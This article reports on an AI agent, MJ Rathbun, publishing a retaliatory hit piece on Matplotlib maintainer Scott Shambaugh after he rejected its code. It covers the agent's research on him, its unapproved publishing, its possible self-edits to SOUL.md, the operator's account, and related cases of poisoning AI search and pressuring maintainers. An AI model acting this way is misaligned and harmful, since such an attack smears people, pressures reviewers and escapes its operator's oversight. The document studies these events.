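# Reputational attacks by AI agents on open-source maintainers after the Matplotlib incident

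## What happened between the AI agent MJ Rathbun and Matplotlib?

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run Matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language. The post appeared after he closed a code change that the agent had submitted. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions such as submitting code or publishing a web page. Shambaugh called the post a "hit piece" and knew of no earlier such case outside a laboratory test. About nine days passed between the code change on 10 February and the agent's shutdown. The incident raised the question of whether people who reject an agent's work for open-source projects now risk a public smear.

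### The project and the agent

Matplotlib, which has existed since 2001, draws charts from data. NumFOCUS's *An Interview with Tom Caswell, Matplotlib Lead Developer* describes it as a foundational project in scientific Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four posts with that title, puts Matplotlib's downloads at about 130 million a month. Matplotlib is open source, which means anyone may read, change and reuse its code. Like other open-source projects, it depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who review proposed changes and accept or reject them.

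Most proposed changes reach Matplotlib as pull requests on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. A contributor edits a copy of the code and asks the project to adopt the changes. A maintainer reviews them and either merges the pull request into the project or closes it. GitHub also lists a project's issues, which are bug reports and suggestions for improvement. The label "good first issue" marks small tasks that the project reserves for newcomers to learn on.

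MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenClaw connects to several messaging platforms, so an agent's operator (the person who sets up and runs the agent) can direct it by chat message. The first OpenClaw code dates from November 2025. The software was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before being renamed OpenClaw around the end of January 2026. The Matplotlib incident followed within two weeks.

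Each OpenClaw agent has a plain-text file, SOUL.md, that sets its personality. The default version, which Shambaugh quotes in his second post, contains instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. It also describes the file to the agent as "yours to evolve". Both the operator and the agent can edit the file, so an agent's personality may change without the operator doing anything.

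Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in the same weeks. According to its home page, as Willison shows it, humans are welcome only "to observe". The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes agents posting there every few hours about topics such as automation tricks and security holes. Shambaugh links the arrival of OpenClaw and Moltbook to a change that Matplotlib's maintainers noticed at the time. Until then, people had pasted in chatbot-written code, but now some agents were submitting contributions autonomously, without a person reviewing them first.

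MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was named crabby-rathbun. Rathbun described its mission on the account's profile page as searching public scientific and engineering projects for small bugs and features to work on, especially in computational physics, chemistry and numerical methods. The account had already copied the code of several such projects, including RDKit, a chemistry library. On the *About MJ Rathbun* page of its website, the agent claimed "a profound expertise" in five programming languages. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the name to Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. This fits the crabs and lobsters that OpenClaw users decorate their agents with.

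### Pull request 31132

On 10 February 2026 the agent opened pull request 31132 in response to a Matplotlib issue labelled "good first issue". The issue proposed replacing one function with another from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays. Matplotlib often needs to combine a list of x-coordinates and a list of y-coordinates into a table with one point per row. The function np.column_stack does this by alternating x and y values in memory. Its proposed replacement, np.vstack().T, copies all the x values and then all the y values, which is faster because each list is copied in one run. The ".T" swaps rows and columns in the way the program reads the table, without moving any data. The two forms are interchangeable only where the arrays have matching dimensions, so whoever makes the change has to check each place in the code.

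In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log published after the attack, the agent says it wrote a script to test whether the replacement was safe, found three places where it was, and edited the three files, which deal with lines, paths and patches (the filled shapes in a chart). The log gives the time for the operation as 20.63 microseconds before the change and 13.18 after it. The saving of 7.45 microseconds, or 36%, matters only to a program that repeats the operation many times.

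Shambaugh had found the possible speedup himself, written the issue, described the solution and run the benchmarks. He says this work took longer than making the change would have, but he left the change for a beginner to make.

Shambaugh closed the pull request after seeing on the contributor's website that it was an AI agent, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. By then, Matplotlib also had a human-in-the-loop rule that required a person to understand, submit and answer for every contribution. Nobody reviewed the code before he closed the request. The maintainers later discussed the speedup and found it too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, and Shambaugh says they would not have merged it anyway.

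Reports differ on the date of the closing. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) dates it to Tuesday 10 February, while Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise, dates it to Wednesday 11 February. The time difference may explain this, since late Tuesday in America is already Wednesday in Germany.

### The attack post

On 11 February, the agent replied with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The log shows that the agent needed no special access to produce it. It used GitHub's command-line tool to fetch Shambaugh's user profile and a list of his pull requests to Matplotlib, under a comment that reads "Research the target". It then wrote the post, added it to its website's files and uploaded them to GitHub, which hosted the public site. Finally, it commented on the closed pull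 request with a link to the post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder."

The agent said that two hours passed between its submitting the code and this public quarrel. Shambaugh later compiled the account's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack post eight hours into that stretch. The two-hour and eight-hour figures can both be right if the agent was active elsewhere for some hours before it opened the pull request.

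In its post, the agent mainly accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It wrote that nothing was wrong with its code and that he had closed the pull request because he had decided that AI agents were unwelcome. This is partly right, because the reason he gave was who had submitted the code, and no one had done a technical review. Shambaugh objects that the post ignored the context, which shows that he was applying a rule and not acting on prejudice. The project had set its policy before the agent arrived, and the issue existed to teach people.

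The agent then claimed that Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity. It described him as threatened by a machine that could do his work, made up thoughts for him ("what's my value?"), and said he was protecting a "little fiefdom". As evidence, it cited his closing of the pull request and his hiding of other bots' comments on the issue. Neither act shows anything about his state of mind, since a maintainer who was merely applying the policy would have done the same.

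The agent used Shambaugh's own contribution history to accuse him of hypocrisy. It counted at least seven of his performance improvements that Matplotlib had merged, and compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36%. The two percentages come from different pieces of code, and a larger one does not make a change more valuable, though this part of the post looks most like evidence and might persuade a hurried reader. Shambaugh had never said that speed was unimportant. His record shows that he cares about performance, which is why he wrote the issue.

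The agent framed these charges in the language of discrimination and ended by asking readers whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who may contribute. Shambaugh says it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". He also says the post presented hallucinated details (plausible inventions by a language model) as fact.

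The agent published *Two Hours of War* the same day. Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it had written a "scathing" post and made it "a permanent public record". It listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons, explaining that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. It planned to watch for a response from Shambaugh, consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". Shambaugh found no attacks by the agent on anyone else.

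### The apology and the publicity

Several Matplotlib developers, including Shambaugh, replied to the agent under the closed pull request. The agent published an apology the same day, Wednesday 11 February, according to The Register. It began, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer", and admitted that the attack had broken the project's code of conduct. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries to Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the agent also promised to respect the project's norms. The Register could not establish whether the agent or a person had written the apology, and was also unsure which of them had written the attack.

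Shambaugh published his own account on Thursday 12 February. He described the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting code for a widely used library, and called it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". Misaligned here means acting against what people intend or would accept. He asked whoever was running the agent to contact him, anonymously if they wished, so they could work out together what had gone wrong.

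The story spread the same day. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, observed that despite its apology, the agent was still working on other open-source projects and blogging about it. The news site Ars Technica also covered the incident but soon retracted its article because it contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to 11 February and uses the word "allegedly" in its title. The entry names neither the operator nor the language model behind the agent.

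Into the following week the agent went on submitting code and writing posts, and nobody claimed it.

### The operator's statement and the shutdown

The operator published a statement on the agent's website around 17 February, about six days after the attack. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* reproduces the opening, in which the writer claims to be a human, declines to give a name and says that the agent had been running for "two weeks or so". The operator called the project a social experiment, denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and released the agent's SOUL.md. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer...* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder found an explanation for why the operator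 had let the agent keep running for those six days.

Shambaugh says in his fourth post that he asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. The agent published one more post, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", detailing its configuration. The account had gone quiet by about 19 February. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), dated 21 February, reports a notice on the GitHub profile that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely". The operator was also deleting the agent's virtual machine (a simulated computer that had kept it away from the operator's own files) and the associated server. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond its public actions on GitHub.

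### Did the attack post come down?

Reports disagree on whether the attack post was taken down. The Register wrote on 12 February that someone had removed it, but could not tell whether it was the agent, the operator or GitHub. NDTV also reported a removal. Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, posted on the security company's community forum in the days after the operator's statement, did too, and linked to a surviving copy of the text. Shambaugh, writing at about the same time, assumed that the post had stayed up after the apology and took this as a sign that no operator was paying attention.

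A broken link could explain some of the confusion. According to Rathbun, the agent's first comment under the pull request contained a malformed address, and the agent deleted the comment and reposted it with the correct one. It had also saved the attack post in two folders of its website. Anyone who followed the first link would probably have seen an error page. The broken link is a weaker explanation for The Register's report, which appeared a day later, when the corrected comment should already have been in place. The Register and Shambaugh could both be correct if the post was briefly removed and then restored, though neither describes this happening.

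Shambaugh's version deserves somewhat more weight because he followed the agent's accounts closely for a week and based an argument on this point, though that doesn't settle the matter. Whether the page was gone made little difference to anyone looking for the text, because GitHub keeps a record of each saved change to a project's files. The Register reported that the page was gone but could still open the saved change containing the attack post.

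## Did the agent decide on the attack by itself?

The agent probably wrote and published the attack post without an order from its operator, but the evidence for this is largely the operator's own word. In his fourth post, which followed the operator's statement, Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations. He puts 75% on autonomous action, in which the operator did not order, review or approve the post. He puts 20% on direction by the operator, who would have ordered the post or seen it happening and approved. The last 5% is for a human posing as an AI, who wrote the post by hand or prompted a chatbot for it. These odds are his personal judgement.

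### The activity record

The GitHub record makes it unlikely that a person was posing as the agent. Shambaugh found activity at regular intervals, day and night, during the 59 hours around the attack, and a person would have had to sleep. The agent did everything through GitHub's command-line tool, which programs can use as easily as people can. It also researched Shambaugh and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than he thinks a person could have done by hand.

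The style of the texts supports the same conclusion. The agent's posts have features typical of machine-written prose, such as bold type, lists, short lead-in questions and a uniform tone, while the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The apostrophes are curly in the statement and straight in the agent's posts, which suggests that the operator typed the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

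None of this rules out the possibility that the operator ordered the attack. If the operator had sent the agent a one-line message asking for a post about Shambaugh, GitHub would still show a long run of automated activity with a machine-written attack eight hours into it. Shambaugh took the 59-hour block of activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, but it reveals little about what the operator typed during those hours. He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have revealed the operator's waking hours, but much of the activity was in response to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American GitHub users were awake.

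A few facts count against the idea that the operator ordered the attack. There was little reason to expect the post to attract attention, and a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise within a day and then attack nobody else. But an operator who ordered the post in a moment of irritation might also have backed down once people objected. Someone created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, which raised suspicions that the attack was meant to make money. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no link to the operator were more likely to have created it.

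### What the operator admitted and denied

By the operator's account, they gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance on its bug-fixing mission. They told it to set up its own scheduled reminders to check GitHub mentions, find projects and respond to issues. They also told it to run a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. In the statement, the operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

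Three short lines of the operator's statement deal with the attack itself. In the first, the operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile. The second reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". In the third, the operator denies reviewing the post before it went up. Taken literally, the second line is a confession, but the operator more likely left out the word "not", because the line stands between two denials and contradicts the rest of the statement, in which the operator claims not to know why the agent wrote the post.

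Another apparent slip supports this reading. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a newsletter article about OpenClaw, quotes the operator as saying that the agent was meant to stick to coding and writing about it, "although in the beginning I didn't connect it to moltbook". The "although" makes sense only if the operator meant "did", and according to Shambaugh, the operator also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If the operator confused "did" and "didn't" here, they may well have done so elsewhere. Still, the operator's denial on the central point depends on correcting the operator's own words, which is awkward.

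The operator's six-day delay in stopping the agent is harder to interpret. The operator knew early on that something had gone wrong, because the agent reported the negative feedback after posting its link under the pull request. The operator replied only, "you should act more professional". Shambaugh counts the delay as evidence that the operator directed the attack, since a person horrified by an accident would have stopped the agent sooner. Indifference explains the delay equally well, and so does curiosity. Shambaugh himself guesses that the operator was curious to see how the experiment would play out.

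In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that it was told to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments only after the Matplotlib incident. This fits what the operator said. However, the agent also named its own account as the one that had deployed it and given it the instructions, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

The operator's messages to the agent would probably show whether it decided on the attack by itself, but nobody else has them. The operator published SOUL.md without any logs, and said that the agent had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Deleting the agent's virtual machine would remove any history stored on it. The operator is also anonymous. Posting the statement on the agent's website proves that the operator controls the site, but the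 operator could have invented all of it, including SOUL.md.

### A combative file or a drifting one

If the published SOUL.md is genuine, it partly explains the tone of the attack. It opens by telling the agent that it is important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" Under the heading "Core Truths", it tells the agent to have strong opinions, swear where it fits and support free speech. The passage most relevant to the attack, headed "Don't stand down", tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. A section called "The Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and calls everything else "fair game".

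Shambaugh's 75% covers two accounts of where this text came from, and he doesn't give separate odds for each. In the first, the operator wrote the file nearly in its current form, and the attack was a predictable result of a combative personality, even if the operator never intended it. In the second, the agent edited the file until it drifted from what the operator wrote.

Drift is possible because an OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory of the last one and relies on files, including SOUL.md, to learn who it is and what it has been doing. If it rewrites a line, the next session starts from the new version and may rewrite it again. Small changes can build up this way, and the agent can add ideas it has picked up elsewhere, for instance on Moltbook. Shambaugh compares the process to a random walk influenced by the starting text and the places where the agent spends its time.

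The spelling is the best clue. Language models rarely write "Your a" for "You're a", or "ammendment" for "amendment", as the free-speech passage does, while the operator's statement is full of such mistakes. The operator claimed not to know when the passages on free speech and on not standing down were added or changed. That is hard to believe about the misspelled free-speech sentence, though the agent may have added a heading to something the operator wrote. "Don't stand down" has no such mistake, so either of them could have written it.

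The file also contains an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any change to it. If the agent did rewrite those passages, either it didn't follow this instruction or the operator ignored the notice. Shambaugh thinks the operator supplied several lines, the agent made some edits, and the operator monitored the result loosely.

People also disagree about how combative the file is. 12 Grams of Carbon calls it "a very tame configuration" that never told the agent to be malicious. Shambaugh finds it remarkable for being so ordinary. It has none of the elaborate prompts that people use to jailbreak a model, or get round its safety training. Both are right that the file contains no order to harm anyone. But an agent told not to let people bully it could interpret a refusal as bullying, and MJ Rathbun's post did treat the closing of its pull request as discrimination.

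### How a post could follow without an order

The agent could go from the refusal to the attack post without a new decision by the operator. OpenClaw agents act on a timer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals. The agent looks at what is new, decides whether to respond, and goes dormant until the next check. MJ Rathbun's scheduled reminders worked the same way on GitHub.

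The agent would have found at one of these checks that Shambaugh had closed its pull request. The language model then had to produce a response. The operator had given it standing instructions to answer comments itself, and SOUL.md encouraged it to answer forcefully. It needed only a couple of commands to find material on Shambaugh.

The operator had asked the agent to blog frequently about its dealings on GitHub, so a post about the refused pull request was close to what the operator had asked for. The agent only had to make the post about the person who refused it. It published the text with the same kind of command that it used to upload code, and no step required the operator's approval.

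The agent's log of the day appears to come from this routine. Rathbun recorded the closed pull request as an "Obstacle encountered", and a later list of obstacles includes a command that the system could not find. Like a work journal, the log has headings for what the agent had learned and what it would do next. A program that writes up every setback this way could produce a hostile entry about a maintainer without anyone asking for one.

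This makes an unprompted attack plausible but does not prove that one took place, because the agent would have carried out an order to attack just as easily under the same setup.

### The case for a human behind the post

Before the operator's statement appeared, Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that the available evidence pointed to a careless person directing the agent "under tight constraints". Its main evidence was an earlier post on the agent's blog, titled "Today's Topic", which seemed to be a template that someone had published without filling in. Square brackets marked blanks for the subject, the key insight and the most interesting finding. To Gizmodo, this looked like an instruction to write as if routine bug fixes kept producing discoveries.

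Gizmodo was right about the blogging, since the operator later confirmed telling the agent to post often and reflect on its work. An agent expected to find a story in every task may well exaggerate a minor refusal. But the template sentences that Gizmodo quotes are about lessons learned, and none of them mentions maintainers or rejected code. They are evidence that somebody prescribed the form of the posts, but they don't show that anybody told the agent whom to attack. It is also unclear who wrote the template, since the agent could have drafted it after being told to blog.

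Others doubted on general grounds that the agent had acted by itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier only called the affair interesting in *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post on his blog Schneier on Security, but a reader named Daniel Feenberg argued in the comments that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, doubted that any current agent would do such a thing without some prompting. Programmers elsewhere online argued that people write nasty posts every day, while an agent writing one unprompted would be new, so the default assumption should be that a person was behind this one until someone produces evidence against it.

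Feenberg's point is correct, and it is the main reason to keep the probability that someone ordered the attack well above zero. The argument from novelty is weaker. Another commenter on Schneier's blog replied that people with experience of OpenClaw say it is technically capable of everything the agent did. In laboratory tests, models had also threatened people without being told to, so the behaviour was less novel than it seemed.

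A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne had a more specific theory. She found the attack too sharp a break from the agent's usual tone and suspected role-play. On her account, the operator had invented a character and enjoyed playing it, took the refusal personally because it was aimed at what the character was, and retaliated in the character's voice. This would explain why the post sounds so aggrieved, and a single angry prompt could have been enough to start the attack. The theory is hard to test without the logs, but it is the most believable version of the scenario Shambaugh put at 20%.

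Sceptics can also point to a statistic that Shambaugh himself cites when considering whether a human posed as an AI. He says an early Tsinghua study, by Li, estimated that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, though he adds that it is unclear whether this means people prompting agents or people posting by hand. The study's figure is narrower than his description suggests.

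Li measured how evenly each Moltbook account spaced its posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero, and one that posts in irregular bursts scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced and the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous. The remaining 29.9% fell in between. These are shares of accounts, so they don't show how much of the activity was human-influenced. On Li's theory, irregular timing usually comes from a person prompting a real agent at odd moments, not from a human posing as a bot. In MJ Rathbun's case, that person would be the operator.

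The classification is uncertain even for Moltbook. Li had to leave out 82% of accounts because they had posted too little, and had no accounts of known type to check the method against. The main check was a shutdown of the site, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, as accounts with attentive owners should, but this is hard to reconcile with Li's statement elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

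Li also traced six kinds of Moltbook post that had made headlines, including claims of AI consciousness and manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. This seems to be only weak evidence for doubting dramatic stories about OpenClaw agents, because Li could classify the originating account in only four of the six cases. About 15% of accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one roughly half the time. The fall in anti-human posts after the shutdown, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, is better evidence that people had been keeping that theme going. But these findings may not apply to the Matplotlib incident, because a closed pull request did not have Moltbook's large audience waiting for strange behaviour.

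The sceptics' case does not change Shambaugh's ranking, but the gap between his 75% and 20% estimates depends on how much one trusts an anonymous operator who has a motive to play down their own role. A more cautious reader could put the two figures closer without ignoring any of the evidence.

### Where the answer matters

Shambaugh thinks people care too much about this question, since the next target would face the same kind of post either way. He argues that if the operator ordered the attack, then targeted harassment now takes little effort and is nearly untraceable. If the agent attacked without being told to, he argues, then anyone who wanted such an attack could easily cause one on purpose.

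The damage to a person's reputation doesn't depend on whether a human ordered the attack, because a stranger who finds the post in a search reads the same accusations either way. But a human's involvement can affect how safe the victim feels. In his third post, Shambaugh says he was well prepared partly because he already knew that an AI agent had written the attack, so he did not take it for the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him physically. A maintainer who learned that a human had ordered the attack would have more reason to worry about what that person might do next.

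In one reply to the operator, quoted by 12 Grams of Carbon, he calls minimally prompted behaviour "a worse scenario than someone intentionally steering the agent". He argued that bad actors could easily scale up something that happens by random drift, and that it would show that misaligned agents are a real risk.

How much the operator is to blame depends largely on the answer. An operator who ordered the post meant to hurt someone. One who wrote a combative SOUL.md and stopped watching was careless. If the agent rewrote the file, the operator was careless in a different way, by letting a program change its own instructions and publish without supervision. In all three cases, the six days after the attack count against the operator, because by then the agent had reported the complaints.

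Whether the agent acted alone matters even more for prevention. If it did, requiring a person to approve each post before it goes online would probably have stopped the attack, provided the operator read the posts. Preventing the agent from editing SOUL.md would have helped only if the agent had changed the file. Neither measure would stop an operator who wanted the attack, since that person would approve the post and could write SOUL.md to suit. Maintainers would need a way to trace an agent to such an operator.

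## What harm can such an attack do to a maintainer?

An attack post can damage a maintainer's reputation, put false material where search engines and chatbots will find it, and pressure the maintainer to accept code or give up reviewing. In Shambaugh's case, some readers believed the agent, MJ Rathbun, and a news site covering the story published quotations he had never written. Matplotlib did not merge the code despite the pressure. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) classes the case as harm to people who are not users of the system. Shambaugh had no part in running the agent and could not change its settings or switch it off.

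### Readers who saw only the attack

Anyone who followed a link to the agent's blog got one side of a dispute. Readers could confirm in a minute that the person it named, the figures it used from his record and the event it described were real. Learning what the agent had left out took longer, because they had to open the GitHub thread. Shambaugh cites the "bullshit asymmetry principle", which says that refuting a false claim takes far more work than making one.

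He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog and less often where people had read his own account or the full GitHub thread. This is an impression. He doesn't say how many comments he read or how he sorted them, and a person under attack probably notices the hostile ones more. Some commenters may also have disliked Matplotlib's rule without believing what the agent wrote about his character. But if he is right about the pattern, more than a quarter of the people who saw only the attack post must have sided with the agent.

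A comment under the same post, signed by an OpenClaw agent called Ember and posted by its operator, soon restated the estimate as "the 25% persuasion rate", which made it look firmer than it was.

### What a recruiter's chatbot would find

Shambaugh expected people to handle the post better than software would. He thought a person who found it by searching for his name would probably be confused and would ask him about it or click through to GitHub. But a recruiter might ask ChatGPT to review his job application, and the chatbot might report that he was "a prejudiced hypocrite". He wondered whether it would sympathise with a fellow AI, though Ember's comment took his side. Even without sympathy, the chatbot could repeat the accusation if it found the post and summarised it.

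An AI-search service turns the user's question into search queries, fetches and ranks candidate pages, and uses a language model to write an answer from selected passages. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a newly published page gets through these steps. The researchers made up a concept that did not yet appear on the web and posted about it on public platforms that such services often cite. Eight of the ten services they measured cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to spread a fabricated research topic, and one service cited the vendor's material within an hour.

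Whether a page gets cited depends a lot on where it is hosted. In the same study, articles on a self-hosted WordPress site were still uncited after a week, even when there were 40 of them. MJ Rathbun's blog was a new personal site, so it may have been more like the WordPress site than the popular platforms.

Search engines and chatbots can still pick up false claims from personal sites, though. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote on his own little-visited site that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google and ChatGPT were repeating this within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival claim about herself, but it didn't displace his. Germain thinks this was partly because his BBC article about the experiment repeated his claim while explaining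 that it was false.

This is awkward for anyone answering an attack, because a rebuttal has to mention the accusation. But after the publicity, Gizmodo found Google answering that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. Shambaugh is in a similar position to Germain, since a chatbot asked about him can now draw on his four posts and plenty of news coverage. If nobody had written about a maintainer before, the attack post might be the chatbot's only source.

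An official record may help too. *GEOHunter* (2026) examines a network that plants promotional articles for AI systems to pick up. When the researchers asked AI assistants whether the network's clients were reliable, the assistants cited at least one article defending the client in 18% of 50 answers. But they still mentioned a stock-advisory client's regulatory penalty in 19 of the 25 answers about that client. A volunteer falsely accused of prejudice has no such record, because no regulator certifies that people are fair-minded.

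None of these experiments involved an accusation against a private person. A Norwegian case did, although nobody had planted the false claim. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), ChatGPT said that a man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The digital rights group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf, and ChatGPT now searches current news articles for information. Searching should reduce fabricated claims, but it is also how an attack post would reach an answer. A recruiter cannot rely on the citations to check the answer either. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI search engines gave incorrect news sources 60% of the time.

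Shambaugh reports that when he asked several chatbots about his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers suggested that this happened because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. A chatbot that refuses to continue neither spreads the accusation nor corrects it.

### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

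Ars Technica published an article about the incident on Friday 13 February, the day after Shambaugh's first post. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, wrote it. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content can "become part of a persistent public record". Ars had not contacted him.

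After Shambaugh objected, the outlet pulled the article later that Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, probably because the editor's note explaining it appeared on Sunday 15 February. In the note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". He said Ars had apologised to Shambaugh and that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

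Edwards took the blame the same day. He wrote that he had been working in bed with COVID and a fever, and had tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool failed because the post dealt with harassment, which conflicted with the tool's content policy. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. He put the paraphrase in quotation marks without checking it against the blog. He added that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Orland had no role in the error.

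Shambaugh had instead guessed that ChatGPT made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers. If Edwards's account is right, ChatGPT had the text and still produced incorrect quotations.

Harrison Dupré was the first to report, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, that Ars then fired Edwards. Ars never confirmed this. On 27 February its creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the readers' comment thread, saying that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken" and that Ars does not comment on personnel decisions. By the next day, Edwards's author page described him in the past tense. Lawson also promised readers a guide to how Ars uses AI. The blog Random Chaos dates the policy's latest update to 22 April 2026.

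The retraction was a bigger problem for Shambaugh than the invented sentences, which were not hostile to him. He might have agreed with some of them. But some people took the statement that the story "did not meet our standards" to mean that the attack itself had never happened. He asked Ars to restore the full text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

A sick reporter, not MJ Rathbun, made this error while using two other AI tools. It is still a harm of being in the news, since each retelling can introduce new errors. Shambaugh counts the episode as an example of accountability working. Ars had a reputation to protect, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to blame. No one could put that kind of pressure on an anonymous agent.

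### Pressure on the person who reviews the code

Shambaugh described himself, in security jargon, as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The supply chain is the set of software packages that other programs depend on. Whoever approves changes to Matplotlib decides what code reaches everyone who installs it, so someone can benefit from pressuring that person.

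The agent linked to its attack under the closed pull request, where Shambaugh's fellow maintainers would see it. To get the code merged, the pressure had to embarrass him into reopening the request or push a colleague to overrule him to end the fuss. It might also have convinced him that unpaid reviewing was no longer worth the trouble. The code was not merged, and Shambaugh mainly lost time. He spent hours that day drafting his reply, then talked to several reporters.

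The effect on other maintainers is harder to see. Someone who has read about the case may hesitate before closing an agent's pull request, or may leave it unanswered, and nothing on GitHub would show that a threat was the reason. Manita and Amari point out that AI makes contributions easier to produce without making trustworthy human review any easier. Maintainers therefore have more contributions to turn down, and each refusal now carries a small risk of retaliation.

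People have already shown that pressure on a maintainer can succeed. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a data-compression package found in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share control with an attacker. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches. In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were not being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In June, Kumar wrote that the maintainer had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore".

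Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Someone using the name "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy, then told him to be aware of his own limits and suggested handing part of the work to someone else. A week later, Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By the end of 2022, Tan could add code directly. In February 2024, Tan planted a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. A Microsoft developer discovered it in March after noticing that logins were using too much processing power.

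Kumar and Ens were probably invented for the campaign, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

Their messages were much milder than MJ Rathbun's post but worked much better. They were aimed at a man who worked almost alone and already felt guilty about being slow, and they offered him relief through a helpful colleague. The agent offered Shambaugh only more argument, and he had a written rule and other maintainers supporting him. These two cases suggest that a maintainer's isolation matters more than the harshness of the attack.

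### What an agent changes

The XZ operation lasted almost two and a half years from the first patch to its discovery. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) shows that the attacker spent that time writing code, handling translations and maintaining the build system. The complaints from Kumar and Ens alone stretched over two months. By contrast, MJ Rathbun researched a stranger and published an attack on him within hours and, according to its operator, with almost no supervision. Ten months before the Matplotlib incident, Przymus and Durieux warned that automation could make complex, resource-intensive attacks like the one on XZ simpler.

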